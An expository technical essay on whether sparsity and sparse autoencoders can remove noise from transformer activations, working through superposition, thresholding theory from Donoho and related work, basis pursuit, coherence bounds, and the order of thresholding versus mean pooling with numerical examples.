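# Sparsity as a way to remove noise from transformer activations

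## What counts as noise in a transformer's activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token at each layer as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. An activation contains many kinds of information, such as which word the token is, what language the text is in, what the passage is about, and which token is likely to come next. Someone using activations for a single purpose, such as finding documents on a subject, needs only a small part of this information and wants to remove the rest.

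One proposed way to remove noise from an activation is to make it sparse, meaning that few of its entries are non-zero. The crude method sets small entries to zero. A more elaborate one rewrites the vector as a sum of a few learned directions. In both cases, the hope is that the few remaining entries keep the useful part and leave out the noise. How reasonable that is depends on which of at least three meanings of "noise" is intended, and on where in the transformer the method is applied. The location matters because a transformer adds vectors together at almost every step, and the original vectors generally can't be recovered from their sum.

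### Where values get added together

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer's layers add to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. The total starts as the token's initial vector. Each layer computes an output from the current total and adds that output to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the initial vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

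A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For token $i$, one attention head computes

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a linear function of token $j$'s residual stream and the weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. A head's output is therefore a weighted average over tokens, passed through one more linear map. Several heads run side by side and add their outputs into the same stream.

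The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on one token at a time. It expands the vector into a hidden layer, typically four times as wide as the stream, applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and maps the result back to the original width. The entries of the hidden layer are the block's neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output as a sum over them:

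$$y = \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

Here $k_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is the vector the neuron contributes when active. In the model studied, which had 4,096 neurons per block, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of them. The hidden layer was therefore already somewhat sparse, but the output still mixed hundreds of vectors. In every layer, for at least 68 per cent of inputs, the top-scoring next token for the block's output was not the top-scoring token for any single neuron.

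Two more sums happen outside the network, when people use activations. A search system needs one vector per text and often gets it by averaging the token vectors, which is called mean pooling. A researcher who wants to change a model's behaviour may average over whole examples. For instance, in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) subtracted the mean activation over texts in one language from the mean over texts in another. The difference is a steering vector, which can change the language of the output when added to the activations while the model writes.

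Averaging vectors also filters noise. If each of $n$ vectors has its own independent random error, the error in their average is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Averaging does not shrink what the vectors have in common, including any unwanted component.

### Interference, irrelevant content and outside error

Interference is a false signal that arises when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature is a property of the input, usually modelled as a direction in activation space. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. If features outnumber dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles. An active feature then produces a small signal in the readout of every feature whose direction overlaps with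 its own, and this signal corresponds to nothing in the text.

Noise can also be accurate information that is irrelevant to the task, such as the language of a text in a search by subject. *LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used mean-pooled vectors to search a collection of documents in ten languages with Chinese queries. The wrong documents in the top 20 results included an average of 17.0 per query in Chinese and 0.4 in the other nine languages combined. The vectors were matching on language instead of subject. Mean pooling may well make this worse, since every token in a Chinese text carries some sign of being Chinese.

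When Kim and colleagues removed the components tied to language, ranking quality averaged over the ten query languages rose from 0.536 to 0.653, on a scale where 1 means that all the right documents come first. Converting the vectors to a sparse code and back, without singling out language, gave only 0.541, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing which components to delete. The sparse code was useful because it separated language into components that a person could find and remove.

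Content that is noise for one purpose can be the signal for another. In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) tried to make models answer in a chosen language whatever the language of the question. They treated the subject matter of the sample texts as noise and averaged over 10 million tokens per language, which should cancel most of it. Their dense steering vectors scored 84.5 out of 100 on a measure combining the right language with a relevant answer, against 42.3 for vectors computed in a sparse code. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution that the two scores come from different layers, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. Language identity also affects how well the model predicts text. When Deng and colleagues deleted the two directions most specific to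 a language, the model's predictions got much worse on text in that language and changed far less on text in others.

A rule therefore cannot tell relevant content from irrelevant content by looking only at an activation; it also needs to be given the task. The size of a value is no substitute for the task. Language identity was strong enough in the search vectors to dominate the rankings, so a rule that deleted small values would probably have kept it.

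Noise from outside the network comes from corrupted inputs, wrong labels and small samples. A corrupted input, such as a garbled word, changes the token vectors before the first layer, so the network computes accurate features of the wrong text. Sparsity has no obvious way to correct this. Wrong labels distort averages over examples. If a tenth of the texts in each of two sets belong in the other, the expected difference between the averages keeps its direction but loses a fifth of its length. Labeling mistakes that are more common for one kind of text could also change the direction. Sparsity is more promising for reducing the error from small samples. An average over 100 examples has ten times the random error of an average over 10,000. That error tends to spread thinly across all coordinates, whereas a real signal, in suitable coordinates, is concentrated in a few, so deleting the small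 coordinates should remove more error than signal.

### From image patches to language models

That last argument and the search for suitable coordinates both predate transformers. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated an image as a weighted sum of basis functions, which are small patterns that may overlap. Their algorithm learned the patterns by minimising a function with two terms. The first was the squared error between the image and its reconstruction, their measure of preserved information. The second was a penalty that grew as activity spread over more weights. On artificial images built from known components, the algorithm recovered the components, even those that were not at right angles to each other. On 16-by-16-pixel patches of ten nature photographs, it learned 192 patterns, most of them small, oriented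 and edge-like, much like the patterns that drive simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals. Principal components analysis, which looks for orthogonal directions of greatest variance, does not produce such patterns. The sparse code's reconstructions had a squared error equal to 10 per cent of the variance in the images.

Language researchers applied the idea to word vectors, which preceded transformers and represent each word with one fixed vector. In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues converted them into sparse vectors, optionally containing only zeros and ones. Their reasons included interpretability and stability under noise. The sparse dimensions made more sense than the original ones in a test where people had to spot the word that did not belong. Arora and colleagues showed in 2018 that a word vector splits into a few parts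 that correspond to meanings. In one such decomposition, "apple" is 0.22 mobile and IT, 0.16 fruit, 0.11 organism, 0.09 dessert and 0.42 everything else.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, carried this over to a transformer, with Olshausen among the authors. They modelled every activation in the 12-layer language model BERT as

$$x = \Phi\alpha + \epsilon$$

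where the columns of $\Phi$ are a dictionary of directions, $\alpha$ is a sparse list of non-negative weights and $\epsilon$ is random noise that they assumed to be small. Some of the directions they found stood for one sense of a word. Others responded to runs of adjectives, or to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets.

Finding $\alpha$ in this scheme takes an iterative search for each activation. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, replaces the search with a small network that computes $\alpha$ in one pass. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Shortly afterwards, in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained them on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Their largest dictionary had 131,072 directions.

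### A sparse autoencoder worked by hand

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a code $f$, and a decoder, which turns the code into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The entries of $f$ are called latents, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction belonging to one latent. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

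$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty equal to the sum of the latents multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ (a single number, unlike the list of weights above), so a larger $\alpha$ gives a sparser code. The directions have fixed length because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions long. Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights in the encoder and the decoder. Some later designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the largest latents.

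In a small example, an activation has two dimensions and the dictionary has three directions, evenly spaced around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The same directions encode and decode, there are no biases, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the activation $x$ is (2, 0.3), its dot products with the three directions are 2, −0.74 and −1.26. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (2, 0). The squared error is 0.09 and the penalty is 1, so the loss is 1.09. A code with two active latents, roughly (2.17, 0.35, 0), would reproduce $x$ exactly, but its loss would be higher, at 1.26.

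The sparse code therefore has the lower loss, and the SAE drops the 0.3. This removes noise if the 0.3 came from interference or random error, but it removes information if the 0.3 was a faint trace of the second feature. The loss is calculated the same way in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

This encoder can make worse errors. Suppose the first feature is present with strength 2 and the second with strength 1, so $x$ is (1.5, 0.87). The dot products are now 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The code misses the second feature entirely because the two directions partly cancel. An iterative search with a small enough penalty would get close to the right answer, (2, 1, 0). Bricken and colleagues still chose the weaker encoder, partly because it can handle very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the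 language model itself, with its own one-pass layers, cannot access.

### Keeping information, reading it and understanding it

An SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and it usually contains less. In the example above, (2, 0.3) and (2, −0.3) get the same code, so no later step can distinguish them from the code. If a sparse representation works better than a dense one for some task, it must have made the information easier to extract or protected it from a later step, such as averaging, that would have blurred it.

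Yun and colleagues give an example of sparse coding making information easier to extract. One of their directions responds to the word "left" in the sense of leaving. Using only the strength of that direction at layer 4, a simple classifier could tell the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 96.5, against 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The dense vectors already contained this information, but the sparse code put it in a single number. The comparison did not include a simple classifier on the same dense vectors, which would have been a fairer test of sparsity.

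Whether a person can understand the code is a separate question. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe what activates each latent, then measured how well the description predicted the latent's activity on other text. SAE latents scored far better than neurons or principal components in the early layers, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. A more compact code is also not always easier to understand. Bricken and colleagues looked for a measure of total information that would identify the best dictionaries, but gave up on it because codes with hundreds of active latents could score better than much sparser ones, and the scores did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that a latent can predict something well without being a variable that the model uses.

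Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the latent is active. Arabic script accounts for only 25 per cent of tokens when the latent is barely active, but 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. A cut-off that ignored weak activations would therefore remove most of the false positives. But the latent is also inactive on some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), where a different latent is active instead. A zero in a sparse code can therefore mean either that the feature is absent or that another entry holds the information.

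## The mathematics of thresholding, and why its order relative to averaging matters

A cut-off on an activation trades false positives against missed features. In the early 1990s, statisticians worked out where to put such a cut-off for measurements in which noise can look like a discovery. *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding*, which covers results Donoho presented in 1992, gives the example of geophysicists studying the boundary between the Earth's core and mantle, who may be tempted to read meaning into every bump. The same mathematics describes what an SAE does to an activation, and shows why applying a cut-off before averaging can keep entirely different features than applying it afterwards.

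### Soft, hard and top-k thresholds

Donoho and Iain Johnstone modelled their data as $n$ observed numbers,

$$y_i = \theta_i + \sigma z_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is a true value, $\sigma$ is the noise level, and the $z_i$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to estimate all the $\theta_i$ with a small total squared error. In their case the numbers were wavelet coefficients, which describe a signal as a sum of short waves of different widths and positions. In a transformer, they could be one latent's values on $n$ tokens, before any zeroing.

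Soft and hard thresholding both set every value between $-t$ and $t$ to zero. They differ in what they do to the rest:

$$\mathrm{soft}_t(y) = \mathrm{sgn}(y)\,\max(|y| - t,\, 0), \qquad \mathrm{hard}_t(y) = \begin{cases} y & |y| > t \\ 0 & |y| \le t \end{cases}$$

With a cut-off of $t = 3.5$, an observed 5 becomes 1.5 under soft thresholding and stays 5 under hard thresholding. Soft thresholding therefore underestimates every strong value by about $t$, an error known as shrinkage. Hard thresholding avoids this error but is discontinuous at the cut-off, so 3.49 becomes 0 while 3.51 is unchanged. Top-k thresholding keeps the $k$ largest values, so its cut-off depends on the data.

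Donoho and Johnstone set the cut-off at

$$t = \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}$$

which statisticians call the universal threshold. The reason for the formula is that, as $n$ grows, the chance that all $n$ noise terms stay below this level approaches 1. The threshold rises slowly, from 3.46 noise levels for 400 values to 4.29 for 10,000. At 400 values there is still a chance of about one in five that some noise term gets past it in one direction or the other.

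Donoho proved that with this cut-off, and with probability approaching 1, soft thresholding never makes any estimate larger in size than the true value. If the data are pure noise, every estimate is then exactly zero. Shrinkage is the price of this property. The expected squared error also has a bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_i (\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)^2 \;\le\; (2\ln n + 1)\Big(\sigma^2 + \sum_i \min(\theta_i^2, \sigma^2)\Big)$$

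The sum on the right is the error of an oracle that knows whether to keep or drop each value. Keeping a value adds $\sigma^2$ to the expected error because the noise stays in, and dropping it adds $\theta_i^2$ because the signal is lost. Soft thresholding lacks this knowledge, and the bound on its error is about 13 times as large when $n$ is 400. Even so, it can be much better than doing nothing. If one true value is 5, the other 399 are zero and $\sigma$ is 1, the bound is 26, whereas the raw data have an expected error of 400.

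The bound is much weaker when the signal is spread out. If all 400 true values are 0.5, it comes to about 1,300, which is more than the error from leaving the data alone. To be useful, the theorem therefore needs both well-behaved noise and coordinates in which most true values are close to zero. Donoho said explicitly that his results depended on wavelets. Thresholding in the Fourier basis, which uses waves that run through the whole signal, cannot match those results over such a broad range of functions.

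### Dictionaries with more directions than dimensions

Wavelet coefficients can go through the threshold one at a time because the directions behind them are at right angles. An SAE's directions overlap, so a change in one latent alters the best value of the others. Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, dealt with this by choosing all the weights together. Their method, basis pursuit denoising, solves

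$$\min_\alpha \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - \Phi\alpha \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the directions. Apart from the constants, this is the loss that a basic SAE minimises in training. They set $\lambda$ to $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln p}$ for a dictionary of $p$ directions of length 1.

When the directions are at right angles and there are as many of them as dimensions, the problem splits into a separate problem for each weight $\alpha$, which is to minimise $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde y - \alpha)^2 + \lambda|\alpha|$, where $\tilde y$ is the dot product of the data with that direction. For a positive $\alpha$, setting the derivative to zero gives $\alpha = \tilde y - \lambda$. If $\tilde y$ lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the minimum is at $\alpha = 0$. This is soft thresholding, so basis pursuit denoising generalises soft thresholding to directions that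 are not at right angles.

Choosing the weights together can matter a great deal. Chen and his co-authors built a noisy signal from two sine waves of nearly the same frequency. Matching pursuit, which adds the best single direction at each step, first chose a frequency halfway between the two, and its later steps did not correct the error. Basis pursuit denoising found both frequencies, but it was slow. On a workstation of the time, decomposing a noiseless signal of 1,024 samples took 448 seconds, compared with 51 for matching pursuit.

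The results also depended on the dictionary. With a dictionary of sudden steps, the method removed noise from a blocky signal very well but left staircase marks on a smooth curve with a sharp peak. A dictionary that combined wavelets with tapered steps did better on the curve.

How much can a sparse search guarantee when directions overlap? The standard answer uses the dictionary's coherence, which Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise*, define for directions of length 1 as

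$$\mu = \max_{i \ne j} |a_i \cdot a_j|$$

Coherence, $\mu$, is the overlap of the two most similar directions. *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise* (Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov, 2006) proved that if coherence is low and the true code is sparse enough, the error in the recovered code is at most proportional to the noise. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten, 2010) states that, for an exhaustive search for the sparsest code, the true code must have fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ non-zero entries. The condition for basis pursuit is about twice as strict.

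The earlier example with three evenly spaced directions has a coherence of 0.5, so the guarantee covers codes with fewer than 1.5 non-zero entries, meaning only one. With two entries, the code may not be unique. The activation (1.5, 0.87) is twice the first direction plus the second, but it is also the first direction minus the third. Both codes have two entries, so sparsity alone doesn't determine which is correct. Here, requiring non-negative weights rules out the second code and leaves the correct one.

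At realistic dictionary sizes, the guarantee also covers only a small number of active latents. With far more directions than dimensions, coherence cannot be much lower than one over the square root of the number of dimensions. For the SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained with 131,072 directions in 512 dimensions, coherence is at least 0.044, so the guarantee allows at most 11 active latents. A learned dictionary is unlikely to be spread evenly enough to reach that minimum, and a single pair of near-duplicate directions lowers the limit to one. These limits describe the worst case, and Donoho and colleagues found that recovery on synthetic examples was typically far better than their bounds.

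An error proportional to the noise is still a weak guarantee, since a method can meet it without removing any noise. Ben-Haim and colleagues explain that no stronger guarantee is possible for arbitrary noise, because the noise might be a combination of the active directions, and then even an oracle that knew those directions could not separate it from the signal. Random noise is much easier to remove because it spreads over all dimensions. If $s$ directions are active in $n$ dimensions, and $s$ is below $1/(3\mu)$, the oracle's expected squared error in the code is at most $1.5s\sigma^2$, while the noise in the data totals $n\sigma^2$. For seven active directions in 512 dimensions, the error is at most $10.5\sigma^2$ and the noise totals $512\sigma^2$. If the code is sparse enough, basis pursuit denoising, a refined matching pursuit and simple thresholding all have, with high probability,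 a squared error no larger than the oracle's multiplied by a constant and the logarithm of the dictionary's size. The logarithmic factor is unavoidable when the active directions are unknown.

### Thresholds inside sparse autoencoders

An SAE takes only one pass. *Why Simple Shrinkage Is Still Relevant for Redundant Representations?* (Elad, 2006) explains why one pass often works by showing that taking dot products with an overlapping dictionary and thresholding them amounts to the first iteration of an algorithm for basis pursuit denoising. Each later iteration subtracts the current reconstruction from the input, takes the dot products of the remainder with the dictionary directions, adds them to the code and thresholds again.

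In the three-direction example, the first pass on (1.5, 0.87) missed the second feature and left a remainder of (0, 0.87). With no penalty and negative values set to zero, the second pass gives feature values of (1.5, 0.75, 0), the third gives (1.88, 0.75, 0), and further passes approach the correct (2, 1, 0). An SAE stops after the first pass, although its encoder can learn weights that partly compensate for this.

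*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) uses the same one-step argument to sort SAE designs by their thresholds. Penalizing the sum of the latents and forbidding negative values gives one-sided soft thresholding, which subtracts a constant and then applies a ReLU. A penalty $\lambda$ on each non-zero latent gives hard thresholding, the activation function of a JumpReLU SAE. Dropping a value $u$ adds $u^2/2$ to the error and keeping it adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so the best rule keeps $u$ unchanged if it exceeds $\sqrt{2\lambda}$. Allowing at most $k$ non-zero latents gives the TopK SAE.

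Shrinkage appears in the worked example from the previous section, where the activation (2, 0.3) had the code (2, 0, 0) and a loss of 1.09. Lowering the first latent from 2 to 1.75 adds 0.06 to the squared error but takes 0.125 off the penalty, so the loss falls to 1.03. Training therefore pushes the encoder towards latents that are too small, even when the right latents are active. This shrinkage comes from the weights and biases learned under the penalty, since a plain ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged.

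Later designs avoid this. As Lamsiyah et al. describe them, Gated SAEs decide whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, and JumpReLU SAEs learn their thresholds. In both, an active latent can keep its full value. TopK SAEs need no penalty because $k$ fixes the number of active latents. They resemble the simple thresholding that Ben-Haim et al. analysed, except that that method then refits the weights of the chosen directions by least squares.

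Top-k thresholding keeps the same number of values for every token, however many features are active. If $k$ is 50, a token with 60 active features loses ten of them, while a token with 20 leaves up to 30 places that noise can fill. Given pure noise, top-k thresholding still returns $k$ values, so it lacks the property that Donoho considered essential. BatchTopK SAEs reduce the problem by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can keep more values, and they estimate a fixed cut-off for later use. Statistical top-k, a related method that takes less computation, estimates the cut-off from the mean and spread of the values instead of sorting them. BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but results against JumpReLU on the model Gemma-2-2B were mixed when researchers measured the damage to the model's predictions.

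All these SAEs discard negative values. Zhu and his co-authors consider this a mistake, because many properties have two poles, such as male and female or positive and negative sentiment. An SAE without negative values needs two latents for each such property. Their AbsTopK SAE keeps the $k$ values furthest from zero and preserves their signs. In one pair of sentences that differed by one word, the same latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

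AbsTopK, trained on four small models, usually reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU at the same sparsity. The comparison with JumpReLU is less convincing than the one with TopK because JumpReLU's threshold was adjusted by hand to vary sparsity, not learned in training. Two of the models were also steered to behave more safely. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark of harmful requests, from 17.0 to 81.3, while TopK raised it to 78.2. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and 75.2 with TopK. A dense steering vector made from labelled examples did slightly better than AbsTopK on HarmBench in three of four settings, but never did better on MMLU.

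However, allowing signed latents doubles the number of ways for noise to pass a given cut-off and can bring back the ambiguity of the three-direction example. The dot products for (1.5, 0.87) are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so AbsTopK with $k = 2$ and the original directions would keep the first and third latents, although the true features are the first and second. Whether signs help depends on how many features really are opposites.

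### A text of 400 tokens

Producing a single vector for a whole text requires choosing whether to threshold before or after averaging over the tokens. The order doesn't matter for the linear part of an SAE's encoder, because averaging the tokens and then taking dot products gives the same result as taking dot products and then averaging. The threshold is nonlinear, so applying it before averaging can give a different result from applying it after.

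If one latent has independent normal noise with standard deviation 1 on each token of a 400-token text, the universal threshold is 3.46. Only positive values can pass the threshold, as in most SAEs.

Suppose a feature has strength 5 on one token of a 400-token text and is absent from the rest. Mean pooling divides the feature's strength by 400, to 0.0125, but it divides the standard deviation of the noise only by 20, from 1 to 0.05. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 0.25, which makes the feature very hard to detect. A cut-off of 3.5 on the individual tokens works much better. The feature passes unless the noise on its token is below −1.5, which means it passes about 93% of the time. Any other token passes with a probability of about 0.00023, which gives an average of 0.09 false alarms per text. A cut-off on the mean that raised a false alarm in 9% of texts would detect the feature only about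 14% of the time.

Now suppose the feature has strength 0.5 on every token. The mean is still 0.5 and the noise in the mean is 0.05, so the ratio is 10 and the feature is easy to detect. But a single token passes the cut-off of 3.5 only if its noise is above 3, which happens 0.13% of the time. On average, only about half a token out of 400 passes, and averaging afterward cannot recover the signal from the tokens that were cut.

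| Feature | Signal-to-noise ratio of the mean | Expected feature tokens above 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 5 on 1 token | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Strength 2 on 5 tokens | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Strength 5 on 40 tokens | 10 | 37 |
| Strength 0.5 on 400 tokens | 10 | 0.54 |

Thresholding first therefore suits rare, strong signals, and averaging first suits weak, widespread ones. Both orders find a strong feature that appears on 40 tokens, but neither reliably finds a feature of strength 2 that appears on five. If the goal is to measure a common feature's strength as well as detect it, the kind of threshold also matters, since soft thresholding would reduce a typical value of 5 to 1.5 before averaging.

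Longer texts make the difference larger. In a text of 10,000 tokens, mean pooling reduces the signal-to-noise ratio of a feature with strength 5 on a single token to 0.05. The universal threshold rises only to 4.29, so the feature still passes it about 76% of the time.

Rotating the coordinate axes shows why the two cases are mirror images. The 400 values are the coordinates of a vector, and we can rotate the axes so that one points in the direction in which all tokens are equal. The widespread feature has the value 10 on that axis and zero on all the others. The single-token feature has the value 0.25 on that axis, with the rest of its strength spread over the others. So the widespread feature is also sparse and strong, but in the rotated coordinates, and averaging amounts to reading off its one nonzero coordinate.

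This is also why averaging can beat the oracle from Donoho's bound. If all 400 true values are 0.5, the oracle estimates every one as zero, for a total squared error of 100. Replacing each observed value with the mean of all 400 gives an expected total squared error of 1. Averaging does better because it pools tokens that share a value, while the oracle treats each token separately.

The example favors thresholding by considering only one latent. Someone who doesn't know which feature to expect must keep noise out of every latent. For 131,072 latents on 400 tokens, the universal threshold is almost 6, and a feature of strength 5 on one token would exceed it only about 17% of the time. A researcher looking for a particular feature can use a lower threshold and detect much weaker signals.

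### Noise that does not fit the model

Noise in real activations is probably correlated across tokens, because tokens in the same text share a context and attention heads draw on many of the same earlier tokens. The numbers above assume independent noise. Correlation affects averaging more than thresholding. If every pair of tokens has a noise correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise in the mean of 400 tokens is 0.32 instead of 0.05, and the signal-to-noise ratio for the widespread feature drops from 10 to 1.6. The expected number of false alarms under thresholding stays at 0.09, although they will tend to cluster.

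One form of Donoho's error bound allows correlated noise, provided the noise is jointly normal with a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. Elad calls independent normal noise crucial. The two positions are compatible because Elad is concerned with when shrinkage is optimal, while Donoho's bound only limits its error. With correlated noise, a method that used the correlations could do better than shrinkage.

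Noise of unequal size harms thresholding more directly. If ten of the 400 tokens have a noise level of 2 instead of 1, those ten produce about 0.4 false alarms on average, over four times as many as the other 390 combined. A JumpReLU SAE can learn a higher cut-off for a noisy latent, but that cut-off then applies on every token. Top-k thresholding ignores noise levels and keeps the largest values.

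An unwanted component is hardest to remove when it isn't random. Zhu and colleagues write an activation as a sum of concept directions plus a residual, which contains both approximation error and variation from the context that the chosen concepts don't explain. Some of the small values that a threshold removes may therefore be real information. Large values can be equally misleading. Thresholding would not remove the language signal that dominated the multilingual search, whether it came before or after averaging.

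Interference isn't random either, because the active features determine it. If the same features keep appearing together, the interference repeats from token to token and does not average out. Donoho has a more useful result for this case, which assumes no probability distribution for the noise. If an opponent chooses the noise but can move each value by at most $\delta$, soft thresholding at $\delta$ sets every absent feature to zero and estimates each present one to within $2\delta$. Any feature stronger than $2\delta$ therefore stays nonzero.

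## Interference between overlapping features, and how a threshold removes it

In superposition, every feature a network adds interferes with the ones already there. Whether the benefit of the extra features outweighs this interference depends on how rarely features are active and on whether a non-linear step follows the readout.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each of the $n$ features is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network is

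$$x = Wf, \qquad \hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

where $f$ lists the feature values, $x$ is an activation with $m$ dimensions ($m < n$), and column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. The second step has the same form as an SAE's encoder. Training minimises the squared difference between $f$ and $\hat f$, with a weight $I_i$ for the importance of each feature.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

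$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is the error from interference. The best solution gives the $m$ most important features a dimension each and ignores the rest, however rare the features are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a reason that applies to independent features of equal variance. A linear readout of $m$ dimensions can reproduce at most $m$ independent combinations of features, so its error is at least the variance of $n - m$ features, which is exactly the error from dropping $n - m$ features.

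Their smallest example stores two features in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, so that $x = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, whatever the value of $p$. Reading the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ gives the correct values unless both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the total expected squared error is 0.0002, compared with 0.01 for storing only one feature and always reading the other as zero.

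More generally, suppose that only feature $i$ is active, with strength 1. The interference term for another feature $j$ then becomes

$$I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j + b_j)^2$$

The ReLU output for an inactive feature $j$ is zero if its overlap with the active feature is negative, or if the overlap is positive but too small to outweigh a negative bias $b_j$. In either case, the interference adds no error to that output. With five directions evenly spaced around a circle, one active feature of strength 1 gives readouts of 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 and setting negative values to zero gives 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0. This removes all the interference but also lowers the active feature's readout by 0.31, which is the shrinkage of one-sided soft thresholding.

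A network trained to represent five features in two dimensions gave the two most important features a dimension each when all features were usually active, and dropped the other three. When features were zero 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

A threshold can remove the interference only when few features are active at once. If all five features of the pentagon are equally active, their vectors sum to zero and the activation is the same as for an input with no active features, so no readout can recover them.

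Interference can also be useful when features tend to occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto et al., 2026), interference from related terms brought an autoencoder's reconstruction of the feature "Christmas" closer to the right value in 81 per cent of the samples that contained it. When the related terms appeared without "Christmas", the ReLU and a negative bias prevented a false positive. However, the reconstruction was weaker when "Christmas" appeared in an unusual context. A threshold therefore removes the most signal from features that appear without related terms.

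### A thousand dimensions and 100,000 features

Real activations have far more dimensions, which makes the overlaps smaller and their number larger. Take 100,000 random directions of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions. The overlap between two of them averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. If ten features are active with strength 1, the readout of each absent feature is a sum of ten such overlaps, with a standard deviation of

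$$\sqrt{10/1000} = 0.1$$

Each false signal is small, but there are almost 100,000 of them. Their squares add up to about 1,000, while the squares of the ten true values add up to 10. Halving the number of active features would halve both sums, so without a threshold the ratio stays at 100 to 1 (the number of features divided by the number of dimensions), however sparse the features are.

A cut-off of 0.5 is five standard deviations above zero. An absent feature passes it with a probability of about 3 in 10 million, so the expected number of false positives is about 0.03 in total. The ten true features almost always pass. If the features that pass keep their full values, the total squared error falls from about 1,000 to about 0.1.

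| Active features | Standard deviation of interference | False positives above 0.5 | True features missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | almost 0 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 20 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 1,300 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 5,700 | 5.6 |

The method fails quickly as the number of active features rises. With 20 active features, half of the features that pass the threshold are false positives. With 100, false positives outnumber true ones by 60 to 1, and a higher threshold does not help much. Raising it to 1 would cut the false positives to about 80 but also remove half of the true features.

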